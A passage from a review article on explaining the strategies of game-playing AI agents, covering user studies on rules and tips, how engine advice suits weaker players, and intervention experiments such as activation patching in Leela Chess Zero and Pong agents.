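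The method chooses the comparison using the solver's answer for the hand in question, an answer a player at the table wouldn't have. The rule therefore contains hints about that answer. The experiment shows that a written comparison can convey a fine distinction, but not that a reader could find the right comparison alone.

Comparing these hands helps people understand the solver's strategy, but the solver did not find the strategy that way. Solvers typically shift probability repeatedly towards actions that would have done better, until neither player can gain much by changing strategy.

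### A true reason may not be the agent's reason

A method for training a chess model shows how much an explanation can differ from the engine's calculation. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash a puzzle and Stockfish's solution. They told it to write as if it were discovering the answer and not to mention that it had been given one, which they call "feigned discovery".

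Tang and colleagues then trained a small language model, C1, first on about 40,000 of these texts and then by reinforcement learning on more puzzles. C1 solved 48.1% of 900 test puzzles, while the model that wrote the texts solved 40.8%. In a smaller experiment, training on texts written without the pretence lowered the score from about 20% to 16.3%. The invented discoveries are useful for teaching, but they don't record Stockfish's search, because Gemini was given only the final line of play and not the many alternatives Stockfish had examined and rejected.

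A single chess move can show the difference. Suppose White has a queen on c4 and a knight on g5, and Black has a king on h8, pawns on g7 and h7, a queen on d8 and a rook on e8. White moves the knight to f7, where it attacks both the king and the queen. A language model could correctly explain that this fork wins the queen, because Black has to move the king and White can then take the queen.

But White also has a forced checkmate. After the king moves to g8, the knight goes to h6, giving check together with the white queen. If the king returns to h8, White sacrifices the queen on g8, Black's rook has to capture it, and the knight returns to f7 with checkmate. (If the king goes to f8 instead, the queen gives checkmate on f7.) An engine that found this line would play the knight move because it forces checkmate, so the fork would be a correct reason for the move but not the engine's reason.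 The engine would play the same move if we removed Black's queen from the board, because the checkmate would still be forced even though there would be no fork.

Checking the comment against the board wouldn't reveal this. Zheng and colleagues call their measure of supported claims "analytical faithfulness", but it measures whether the claims are true of the game, so the comment about the fork would pass.

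One possible remedy is to give the language model more of what the engine has computed. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a chess commentator. One received only a written summary of the engine's top moves and evaluations. The other, LLAMIA, also received 32 vectors calculated from the engine's activations. The text-only version did not improve at commentary during training, and people preferred LLAMIA's comments for their strategic insight and depth. S I and colleagues call the loss from relying on text "verbalization debt".

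But a model can have the right information without putting it into its explanation. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained language models so that a simple classifier could recover known facts from the activations behind their explanations. For Go commentary, the classifier was 81% accurate at identifying which of ten bands contained the win rate estimated by the engine KataGo. In a similar test on computer code, the classifier was 98.6% accurate, yet the model's fluent explanations described unrelated algorithms.

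Bhaskar and colleagues considered whether QUEEN simply copies Leela's preferred move and adds a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time, so it isn't just copying. Where their moves differ, QUEEN's text can't be explaining Leela's choice. Finding out whether the stated reasons led to QUEEN's own choice requires experiments that alter the text or the position.

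### When a true reason is enough

Someone learning chess may not care how the engine found its move. Pointing out a fork helps them because the same pattern will come up in other games, whereas no person could imitate a search through millions of positions. Human teachers also explain strong moves with reasons that the player who made them may never have considered. To help a learner, an explanation needs to be true and specific enough to act on.

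In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) judge explanations by how well a reader plays after reading them. Their system gives a language model the engine's best move at each turn and up to three strong replies by the opponent, and the model describes the resulting plan. The reader then plays the puzzle against several possible replies, and the test continues with whichever reply the reader handled worst. The score is the estimated chance of winning from the final position.

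In one test, OpenAI's language model o3 was both the writer and the reader. Its average score was 0.62 without help and 0.81 with a plan it had written. The engine scored 0.88. A description based only on the names of relevant concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", raised o3's score to just 0.65. The concepts were accurate, but the description didn't include which moves to play or how to answer the opponent.

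This defence doesn't apply to someone who wants to predict the agent or find its faults. In the knight example, a student who learned about the fork could use it in later games. But if Black's queen were missing, the same student would wrongly expect the engine to look for another move.

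## What kinds of advice result, and do they help people play better?

The methods described so far produce advice in at least five forms, which leave the player with different amounts of work.

| Form | Example | What the player has to know or work out |
|---|---|---|
| Preference list | AlphaDefect's Silent network nearly always takes Coolheaded and never takes Knife Trap | Only the names of the cards |
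| If-then rule | MIPlain's rule: make two pairs and leave the opponent with none | What a pair is, and how many pairs each possible move would leave |
| Numerical threshold | The poker calling rule | The pot, the bet, an estimate of both players' ranges, and some arithmetic |
| Examples to study | The puzzles that four grandmasters solved | The idea the examples share, and when it applies |
| Prompt at a chosen moment | A chess program suggests one move | How to continue after the suggested move |

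A preference list is the easiest of these to use but also the easiest to misuse, because it doesn't account for the situation. A prompt needs no preparation but requires a program to monitor the game.

### Correct rules that make people play worse

Ai and colleagues measure the effect of an explanation as

effect = average accuracy with the explanation − average accuracy without it

where both groups study the same examples. They call an explanation beneficial if the result is positive and harmful if it is negative. A harmful explanation can still be true. All the rules in their experiments came from MIPlain and were correct.

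The researchers first taught noughts and crosses to university students, pupils at a German middle school, and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The explanations had no consistent effect. The researchers think the adults already knew the game too well and the children had too much to take in. They therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which nine territories lie on three islands and contain various resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets match the lines in noughts and crosses exactly, but few people would notice.

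Participants took a test of 15 positions, studied nine examples, and then took the test again with the positions rotated and flipped. In each example they chose between two moves and learned which was right. Half of them also saw an explanation in words and pictures. The main analysis covers 58 Mechanical Turk workers whose first scores were close to average, with 29 in each group.

| Position | Rule in the explanation | Effect on later play |
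|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a winning set | No clear effect |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent with none | Better (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, which the opponent has to block, then make two pairs | Worse (p = 0.005) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect. The test used only five positions of each kind, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

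Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a *cognitive window*, two limits that a rule has to stay within to help a learner. One limits how many rules of the same length a learner could confuse with the right one. MIPlain builds each line of a rule from one of four templates with up to three slots. Each slot can hold one of two basic ideas, making a move or counting pairs, so there are 4 × 2³ = 32 possible lines and 32ⁿ possible rules with n lines. The rule for winning in two moves has two lines, so it is one of 1,024 possibilities. The rule for winning in three moves has seven lines when written out in full, so it is one of about 34 billion.

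The other limit is on the effort needed to apply the rule. The researchers estimate this by counting the symbols a player has to keep track of. Considering a single move in noughts and crosses takes 34 units: 12 for the question and the current position, 21 for the positions before and after the move, and 1 for the answer. A rule can help only if applying it takes less effort than working out the move from the basic rules of the game. The rule for winning in one move fails this test because any player would try to complete a winning set anyway.

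The limits fit the results, but the experiment can't show that they are correct. Ai and colleagues estimated the first limit from how much of the rules participants wrote down afterwards, which gave two lines for the Mechanical Turk workers and four for a group of students. The rule for winning in three moves also requires more looking ahead than the others, and this alone might explain why it confused people. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test a long rule that requires no looking ahead, or a short one that requires a lot.

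The written answers also show that people can use a rule without being able to state it. When Mechanical Turk workers wrote about positions they could win in two moves, only 2 of 37 answers from the explanation group described the strategy well, compared with 1 of 33 from the other group. Nobody in any group described the three-move strategy well.

### Choosing a single tip

If long rules can do harm, one option is to give people only the most useful sentence. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) tried this with a kitchen-management game. The player has to serve four burgers as quickly as possible by assigning jobs to three workers. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, in that order, and the workers differ in how many time steps they need for each job.

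| Worker | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Players see these times only after they have assigned the jobs. They often have to choose between giving a worker an unsuitable job and leaving that worker idle until a better job comes up.

To find a tip, the researchers trained a neural network to play well and recorded people playing without advice. They then scored each candidate tip by adding up, over all the recorded decisions it would have changed,

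gain = Q(s, action under the tip) − Q(s, action the person took)

where Q is the action value estimated from the network's play. Suppose a player lets the chef plate a burger, and the best finish from there is 26 steps. If waiting for the server would have allowed a finish in 23, the tip "Chef should never plate" gets 3 points for that decision. This calculation assumes that a tip changes the decisions people make but not the situations they reach. The researchers used only the records of the weakest quarter of players. They discarded tips that rarely applied or that the network itself would have broken more than half the time. They had also tried combinations of tips in pilot studies, but people could not put them into practice.

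The main experiments randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to four groups. One group received no tip, one received the tip produced by this method, one received the tip that earlier players had recommended most often, and one received a tip based on the most common actions in optimal play, whether or not they matter much. In the first experiment, 1,317 people played three rounds with the full kitchen. In the second, 1,011 other people played two rounds with the full kitchen and then four without the chef.

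| | Steps in last round, full kitchen | Steps in last round, no chef |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 20 | 34 |
| No tip | 23.86 | 37.82 |
| Earlier players' tip | 24.06 | 37.62 |
| Tip from frequent optimal actions | 24.04 | 38.37 |
| Tip from the new method | 22.99 | 37.14 |

(The paper's main text gives 22.5 steps for the new method with the full kitchen, but its detailed table gives 22.99.)

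The new tip helped in both experiments. With the full kitchen, the tip was "Chef should never plate", and 35% of the people who saw it played the last round perfectly, compared with 24% of those without a tip. Without the chef, the tip was "Server should cook twice", and 19% of those who saw it played perfectly, compared with less than 1% in every other group.

The average improvement was much smaller. Without the chef, the tip saved 0.68 steps, about 18% of the gap between unaided and perfect play. The perfect players could account for nearly all of this. If they would otherwise have needed the average 37.82 steps, their improvement alone would lower the group's average by about 0.7. So the tip may have helped a minority a lot and done little for everyone else.

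Many people were slow to accept the tip. The server takes 12 steps to cook a burger, and the players had just learned in the full kitchen that the server should never cook. One wrote, "I ignored the tip at first, but later I used the tip". The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds but stayed below the share who followed the earlier players' tip, "Server should cook once". The earlier players' tip was easier to accept because it was close to what people did anyway, and players given no tip had the server cook once about as often. But that tip is wrong, since perfect play requires the server to cook twice.

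People who received the tip "Server should cook twice" also picked up other parts of the best strategy that nobody had shown them, such as having the server chop only once. But a tip that accurately describes expert play can also make people play worse. "Sous-chef should plate twice", the tip based on frequent actions, is part of perfect play, yet people who received it did worse than those without a tip. It concerns the end of the round, when it is too late to save much time, and it doesn't help with cooking, which causes the main delay.

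### Flowcharts that stay on the screen

A flowchart can give more advice than a single tip because the player answers one question at a time. In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020) tested flowcharts in a game where a monkey climbs a tree by one of six routes. Each route has three steps, and each step leads to a hidden gain or loss. Before moving, the player can pay $1 of game money to reveal any one of these amounts, and can do this repeatedly. The policy they wanted to explain determines which amounts to reveal and when to stop.

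The researchers computed the optimal policy and recorded 64 examples of it in use. Their program, AI-Interpret, groups similar decisions and searches for a simple logical formula that describes them. If no formula scores well enough, the program drops the hardest group to describe and tries again. A flowchart may therefore leave out parts of the policy, and the program checks only that the rest still earns a good score. The researchers then turned each formula into plain questions by hand.

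The game had three versions. In the first, the last step has the largest gains and losses, up to 48. The flowchart's advice is to reveal last-step amounts until a 48 appears, then stop. This works because the first two steps together can change the total by at most 12. In the second version, the largest amounts are at the first step, and the advice is to reveal all three and then move. In the third, the amounts are equally large at every step, and the advice is to look along the most promising route until a 10 appears, then check the two places beyond it.

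Each version had its own experiment with Mechanical Turk workers, half of whom saw the flowchart during the test. Scores are per round. The last two columns give the players' median expected scores, based on the amounts they had revealed before moving.

| Largest amounts | People | Optimal policy | Flowchart followed exactly | People without flowchart | People with flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
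| Last step | 157 | 39.97 | 39.17 | 33.25 | 36.80 |
| First step | 146 | 30.14 | 28.47 | 22.85 | 24.45 |
| Equal at every step | 119 | 9.33 | 7.03 | 4.00 | 6.20 |

The flowchart clearly improved scores in the first and third versions. The gain in the second could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Most people look at the nearest rewards first, so following the flowchart in that version mainly means doing what they would do anyway.

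People with the flowchart also made more of the clicks it recommends. The median share of such clicks was 74% with the flowchart and 47% without it in the first version, and 54% and 34% in the third. Some of this difference may come from the pay, because the flowchart group earned a bonus for following the chart while the other group earned a bonus for its score. The pay also makes the flowchart group's higher scores more convincing, since the other group had the stronger incentive to score well. But the flowchart stayed available throughout, whereas Ai and colleagues took their explanations away before the final test, so these results show only that people play better with the flowchart in front of them.

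A fourth experiment, with 440 people, compared the flowcharts with feedback. After each round, players in the feedback group learned whether their first move had been on the best route, and had to wait if it hadn't. Across all three versions, the median score was 14.25 with feedback and 20.10 with a flowchart. The flowchart again made no clear difference when the largest amounts were at the first step. The feedback was a fairly weak comparison because it covered the choice of route but not the choice of what to reveal, which is what the flowchart teaches. Feedback on each click might have worked better.

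### When the best move is bad advice

The kitchen method calculates a tip's value as if the player will make no mistakes after following it. Chess engines evaluate moves the same way, although a person who plays the recommended move may not be able to handle the resulting position.

Suppose a player can choose between a sharp attack and a quiet move. If the attack continues perfectly, it wins 95% of the time. But it requires five difficult moves in a row, and a single mistake lowers the chance of winning to 20%. This player finds each difficult move 80% of the time and therefore finds all five only about 33% of the time. The attack then wins

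0.33 × 95% + 0.67 × 20% ≈ 45%

of games. The quiet move wins 75% with perfect play and 70% with this player's ordinary play. An engine would recommend the attack, but the player should choose the quiet move. The attack becomes the better choice only for someone who finds each difficult move more than about 92% of the time.

In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues base their chess advice on this idea. They further trained a Leela Chess Zero network on 256 million positions from online games, with the players' ratings as an extra input. The resulting model predicts which move a player of a given rating will make and how the game will end. For each move a in position s, the system estimates Q_H(s, a), the expected result if the player makes that move and then plays as usual. It recommends the move with the highest estimate.

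The same estimates help it decide when to interrupt. The benefit of a suggestion is

gain = Q_H(s, a) − V_H(s)

where V_H(s) is the expected result if the player gets no help. With only one suggestion per game, the best moment is the position with the largest gain. During a live game, though, the system can't know whether a better opportunity will come later. For games with several suggestions, the researchers set a threshold and intervened whenever the gain exceeded it.

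The first experiment tested single suggestions by simulating games from 500,000 positions, with the trained model in place of human players. For players rated 800, the new suggestions raised the win rate by over 2 percentage points more than Stockfish's moves did. For players rated 2400, the difference was only about 0.3 points. Strong players can follow up Stockfish's moves more accurately, so the two kinds of advice help them almost equally.

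Frequent help also favours Stockfish's moves, because the rest of the game depends less on human play when the system makes many of the later moves itself. In simulated games, the new method beat Stockfish's advice for 800-rated players even when it chose up to half of the moves. For 2400-rated players, it was better only when it chose no more than about 5%.

The researchers then recruited 20 people from chess clubs, who played 600 games. Each person played ten games after Stockfish's move, ten after the new method's move and ten after an ordinary human move. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the new method's moves than after the others (p < 0.001). At the lowest level, they won more often than after Stockfish's moves by over 35 percentage points. The strongest players did equally well with the new method and with Stockfish.

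These differences are much larger than a player could expect in ordinary games, because the researchers used only positions where the model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points. They did this because detecting the usual difference of 0.3 to 2.5 points could have taken tens of thousands of games. The model also predicted an advantage of at least 20 points for the strongest players, but that advantage did not appear, which suggests that the model underestimated how well they could follow up Stockfish's moves.

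The games also began after the recommended move had been played, so the experiment doesn't test whether players would accept the advice. This was an important problem in the kitchen experiment, where many people rejected good advice because it looked wrong. The experiment also measures only the result of each game. A player who always gets moves suited to their current ability may never practise difficult ones, so a coach might sometimes prefer the engine's choice.

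### Learning from moves without an explanation

People have also learned from game-playing programs that gave no advice. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro described in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), learned backgammon by self-play. For opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1, backgammon players had long agreed on slotting, which means using the 1 to move a single piece from point 6 to point 5. This risks losing the piece to a hit but can lead to a strong attacking position. TD-Gammon rated splitting, a safer move from point 24 to point 23, more highly. According to the encyclopaedia article *TD Gammon*, tournament players tried the program's move and did well with it, and slotting disappeared from tournaments within a few years.

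There was no control group, but players had good reason to trust their results because the same three rolls come up often. They could copy the move without knowing why it was better and see how it did over many games. Copying is much less useful in the middle of a game of Go or chess, where the exact position may never occur again.

Professional Go players nevertheless improved after AlphaGo. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used the Go engine KataGo to score each move as

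quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

so a player who matches KataGo's choice scores 100%. Quality changed little for 66 years and then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game.

In each game, the researchers identified the first move that created a sequence not found in any earlier game. Before AlphaGo, professionals' new moves scored about 0.61 percentage points lower than their other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, so the difference nearly disappeared.

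Several results suggest that players did more than memorise the programs' moves. The moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games no longer follow any sequence played before. Players got better at replying when an opponent departed from KataGo's choice, where a memorised line no longer helps.

An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), used a 19-month gap to separate the effect of seeing an AI's moves from the effect of studying with AI tools. AlphaGo's games, available from March 2016, showed only its moves. The open-source program Leela Zero appeared in October 2017, followed by similar programs and study tools. With these, players could enter any position, see the estimated chance of winning after each move, and find out how the program would answer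 a move of their own. The study compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals with Leela Zero's choices.

The players improved very little while they had only AlphaGo's moves to study. They improved clearly once they could use the open-source programs, but only in the first 50 moves of a game. Between moves 51 and 140, their play remained about as far from the program's as before. The researchers conclude that professionals learned from seeing the program's reasoning, not just its moves.

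"Reasoning" here means win rates and sequences of moves. The programs gave no rules or verbal explanations for their choices, so the players had to work out the general ideas themselves. They could do this by trying their own move, seeing how much it lowered the chance of winning, and playing through the reply that refuted it. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles also saw its continuations, but they could not have it evaluate their own moves.

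The timing doesn't prove that win rates and continuations caused the improvement. The new programs also let players study any position, including those from their own games, whereas AlphaGo's published games covered only a small selection. Some of the improvement might also be a delayed effect of AlphaGo's moves. Professionals doing military service, who had no access to the programs, did not improve, which is evidence against a delayed effect. But they probably also had less time to practise, which could have held back their play even if the programs had no effect.

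## Do these explanations show the rule the agent actually follows?

Predicting what an agent will do in a new situation, or finding its faults, requires knowing the rule it actually follows. An explanation may match the agent's recorded moves, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the explanation describes that rule.

Suppose five yes-or-no features describe every situation in a game, giving 32 possible situations, and the agent always has the same two moves. Ordinary play reaches only 20 of the 32. Then 2¹² = 4,096 rules, including the agent's own, match the agent's moves in all 20 of those situations and differ only in the other 12. They all have perfect fidelity on the recorded games and produce the same pick rates. As in the campfire example, more games of the same kind don't help. Philosophers of science call this problem *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits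 several theories and isn't enough to tell which one is true.

### Two ways to return a ball

Pong is a real example. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that an agent can return the ball by moving towards the height of either one, as the distilled Pong trees showed. In the invented positions below, the agent's paddle is at height 50.

| Situation | Ball | Opponent's paddle | Rule 1: follow the ball | Rule 2: follow the paddle |
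|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 70 | 68 | Up | Up |
| Ordinary play | 30 | 33 | Down | Down |
| Opponent held still | 70 | 33 | Up | Down |

The first two rows could come from any ordinary game. The third row, which distinguishes the rules, requires an *intervention*. This is a deliberate change to the agent's input, its situation, the game's rules or the network itself, made to see whether the agent's choice changes. A useful intervention changes only something on which the competing rules disagree.

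Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered that trained Pong agents depend on the opponent's paddle. Their agents represent the screen as a list of objects and the distances between them, and VIPER then turns the trained policy into a decision tree. The first clue was that, in one position, the tree's move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The researchers then checked the game and noticed that the opponent closely follows the ball.

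Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The scores of the tree-based agents fell to about the level of random play, and so did those of ordinary networks that learned from screen images. Hiding the opponent's paddle thus tested a hypothesis about the other agents that came from examining the tree. The researchers think the agents may have come to rely on the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the screen. When they removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, it played well whether or not the opponent was visible, so the ball alone provides enough information to play.

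The networks had also never seen a screen with only one paddle in training, so they might have failed simply because the picture was unfamiliar. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, kept both paddles visible but altered the game's memory so that the opponent stands still whenever the ball is flying towards the agent. This makes the game no harder for a player who watches the ball. The table gives typical scores for agents trained with six methods, on a scale from −21 to 21.

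| Training method | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's score hardly changed, and the difference may be due to chance. IMPALA apparently doesn't depend on the paddle, but four of the agents that do had better ordinary results, so someone choosing an agent by those results would have preferred them.

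Blüml and colleagues chose changes that make games easier or leave their difficulty about the same, so that greater difficulty would not explain a drop in an agent's score. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the DQN agent's score fell from 27 to 0 when every car stood still. The researchers also tested 128 people, each on one of 15 games and then on an altered version of it. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the games, though practice may account for some of the improvement because they always played that version last. The agents often lost most of their score on the same changes.

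These results show that most of the Pong agents need the opponent's paddle to move normally. They don't quite show that the agents follow Rule 2, because a score of −15 shows that an agent missed the ball but not where its paddle went instead. A better test would hold the ball's position fixed, place the opponent's paddle at several heights, and check whether the agent's paddle goes to each of them.

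### Saliency maps

Another kind of explanation, the *saliency map*, is a coloured overlay on the screen that marks the areas that most influence the network's output. One way to make it is to blur a small area, measure how much the output changes, and repeat this across the picture. Other methods hide whole objects or calculate the effect of tiny changes to each pixel. When Delfosse and colleagues made saliency maps for the Pong agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that plays properly, but the same agents could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden.

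The interventions behind a saliency map are changes to pixels. Blurring part of a screen usually produces a picture that the game could never show, and the network's response to it may have little to do with normal play. The map also shows only that an area, such as the one around a ball, matters. It doesn't show whether the network uses the ball to decide where to move or for something else.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps. Of these, 40 offered explanations of the agent's behaviour. Researchers gave further experimental evidence for only 3 of the 46.

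They then tested three explanations of this kind by changing the state of the game instead of the pixels. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall so the ball gets behind it and destroys many bricks. The map for one agent had a bright spot on the tunnel, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should move the bright spot with it. Instead, the spot became fainter when the researchers moved the bricks to the left and brighter when they moved them to the right. It also differed in a mirror image of the whole scene.

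This rules out a general response to tunnels wherever they are. But Atrey and colleagues measured the brightness of the saliency map, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at tunnels in some places.

The second test used *Amidar*, a maze game in which the player avoids enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character. The researchers reset the displayed number to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned different rewards under each change, often because it died early, yet the brightness of the score followed almost the same pattern throughout. The agent did use the score, as the map suggested, but the map could not show how, or when changing the score would do harm.

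In the third test, enemies close to the player seemed brighter on the saliency maps than distant ones, as they would be if the agent watched for nearby danger. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness. Atrey and colleagues recommend treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses to test, not as explanations. The Pong maps would have been useful in this way if someone had asked why an agent should need to see the opponent's paddle.

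### Why an agent stopped taking a card

A much more detailed series of interventions concerns Forgotten Ritual, a card for the Ironclad in *Slay the Spire 2*. The card used to give the player energy every time it was played. Since a game update, it does so only if the player has already exhausted another card (removed it from the fight) that turn.

SpireZero's Ironclad agent had taken the card about three times out of four, but after training on the new version of the game, it never took it. The agent might have found the new version of the card too weak to be worth taking. Or it might not recognise the condition, or recognise it but never take the steps needed to meet it. Wang and colleagues, who built SpireZero, ran a separate experiment for each possibility.

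The researchers first measured how much the agent had depended on Forgotten Ritual. After the update, before any new training, the Ironclad agent's win rate fell by 10 percentage points. The update had changed dozens of cards, relics and monsters, so the researchers reversed 78 of its changes one at a time and replayed games with the same random seeds. Restoring Forgotten Ritual alone recovered all 10 points, while the other 77 changes together made little difference. The pick rate could not have shown this, since an agent may take a card often without needing it to win. The experiment shows only how the agent's results changed when the card became weaker, not why the agent took it.

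After the agent had adapted to the update, the researchers gave the card its old rule back. The agent refused the restored card all 156 times it was offered. Its refusals therefore did not reflect the card's strength at the time, a fact the pick rate alone could not have shown. The network identifies a card by its name and a list of attributes, so it may have been unable to tell from the offer that the old rule was back.

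Further training did bring the card back, but slowly. The agent's pick rate for the weakened card had halved within about 35 million decisions. After the researchers restored the card, the agent continued to avoid it for roughly 200 million decisions and needed 400 to 500 million to return to about half of its former pick rate. The recovery began with a few fights in which the game put a copy of the card into the agent's hand. This shows that the preference came from the agent's experience of playing the card, which it had stopped getting because it no longer picked the card. Wang and colleagues compare this to the "hot-stove effect" in human learning, in which people avoid something after one bad experience and so don't find out that it has become safe.

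To find out whether the agent recognised the new condition, the researchers collected positions from fights in which it held Forgotten Ritual together with a card that could exhaust another. The agent rarely wasted Forgotten Ritual by playing it too early, and when the researchers made the exhausting play on its behalf, it often followed with Forgotten Ritual. So the agent recognises when the condition is met, but it seldom makes the play that would meet it. Someone who knew only the pick rate might have wasted effort trying to fix the agent by making the condition clearer in its input.

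AlphaDefect's network behaved the same way in these positions. For a card like this, it receives both the game's on-screen signal that the condition is met and a preview, calculated by the game engine, of what will happen if the player uses the card. The two agree in normal play, so recorded games could not show which one the network uses. Wang and colleagues therefore altered the inputs one at a time and found that the network's decision followed the on-screen signal, not the preview.

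Together, these experiments support a fairly specific rule: the agent plays Forgotten Ritual when the game signals that it will work, but doesn't prepare for it. They don't show how the network calculates this, and they took a lot of work for one card out of hundreds. The method also works best when one change causes most of the effect. A later update changed 40 cards and cut the win rate of the agent for the Fool, another character, from 55% to 21%, but no single card accounted for more than a few percentage points.

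### What a network needs

AlphaDefect's own developers removed whole types of information from the network, an approach known as *ablation*. Chen and colleagues continued training several copies of a partly trained Ironclad network. One copy could no longer tell individual cards, relics and enemies apart, although it still received numbers such as health. Another no longer received the engine's previews, including the damage each card would do and how much health the player would have left. They then tested each copy on the same 1,000 games.

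| Version of the network | Games won | Games reaching the third act |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 57.3% | 85% |
| No identities of cards, relics and enemies | 0% | 31% |
| No engine previews | 49.0% | 82% |

The copy without identities won no games, and it also won none of 86,400 other games during its training. Removing the previews lowered performance by 8.3 percentage points.

These results show what information the network needs to win, but not its rule for using that information. A player who always takes Dark Embrace and one who always refuses it follow opposite rules, yet both have to recognise the card and would play differently if they couldn't. An ablation that removes all card names would not distinguish between them.

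Continued training makes the results harder to interpret. The copy without previews lost almost every game at first, then recovered most of the gap. By the time of the test it had learned to play without them, so it was no longer following the original rule with one part missing, and the 8.3 points are the loss that remained. Chen and colleagues also point out that a network trained without this information from the start might do better or worse than one that loses it late, and they trained each copy only once.

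The two kinds of evidence can differ, as they did for the previews. Removing the previews made the network win less often, so it clearly uses them for something. But when Wang and colleagues tested the decision to play Forgotten Ritual, they found that the preview did not determine it. To learn how a network makes a particular choice, it is better to keep the network fixed and change one input in the position where it makes that choice.

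### Looking ahead inside a chess network

The interventions so far change what the agent receives or the rules it plays under. Researchers can also change the numbers inside a network while it is choosing a move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used this approach to test whether Leela Chess Zero's network considers future moves. They turned off Leela's search, so the network had to choose its move in a single calculation. It could arrive at the same moves either by recognising patterns in the current position, such as the shape of a knight fork, or by working out what will happen next.

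In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network handles each square separately, so researchers can change the information it holds on h4 alone. If the network is looking ahead to the rook move, this change should make it less likely to choose the knight move.

The test works as follows:

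1. The researchers run the network on the original puzzle.
2. They change one detail of the position, such as adding or removing a piece, so that the network's preferred move changes. They choose a detail that hardly affects a weaker network, because simple pattern recognition should mostly ignore it.
3. They run the network on the changed position and save its activations.
4. They run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position.
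5. They measure how much the probability of the correct first move falls.

This is called *activation patching*. Replacing the tenth-layer activations on the target square of the third move (h4 in the example) had an average effect that would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the most important of the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the target of the first move and the square they had altered. Replacing its activations had an average effect that would lower 50% only to about 37%.

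One part of the network carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. This part has about 4,000 of the network's roughly 1.5 million connections between pairs of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting only the connection between those two squares lowered the probability of the correct move by an amount at least equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy. That alone would show only that the information is present, but the interventions show that the network uses it.

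This is good evidence that the network sometimes looks ahead, but the researchers selected the puzzles to make look-ahead likely. They started with 900,000 and kept 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker one did not. In 83% of these, the opponent replies on the same square as the first move, usually because the player sacrifices a piece there. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and explaining all its moves as the result of calculation would go well beyond the evidence.

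Later work supports this caution. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that its look-ahead varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works normally and is then overridden. It concludes that learned priors, the general preferences acquired in training, can override look-ahead. The missed checkmate that Lin and colleagues (2026) traced to the excessive influence of defence-related features may be a similar case.

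The rule a network follows can be hard to state because the same network may work out a sequence of future moves in one position and rely on a general preference in the next. It may also do both in one position, with the preference deciding the move. In that case, an accurate description of its look-ahead could still predict the wrong move.

### Which agent is the explanation about?

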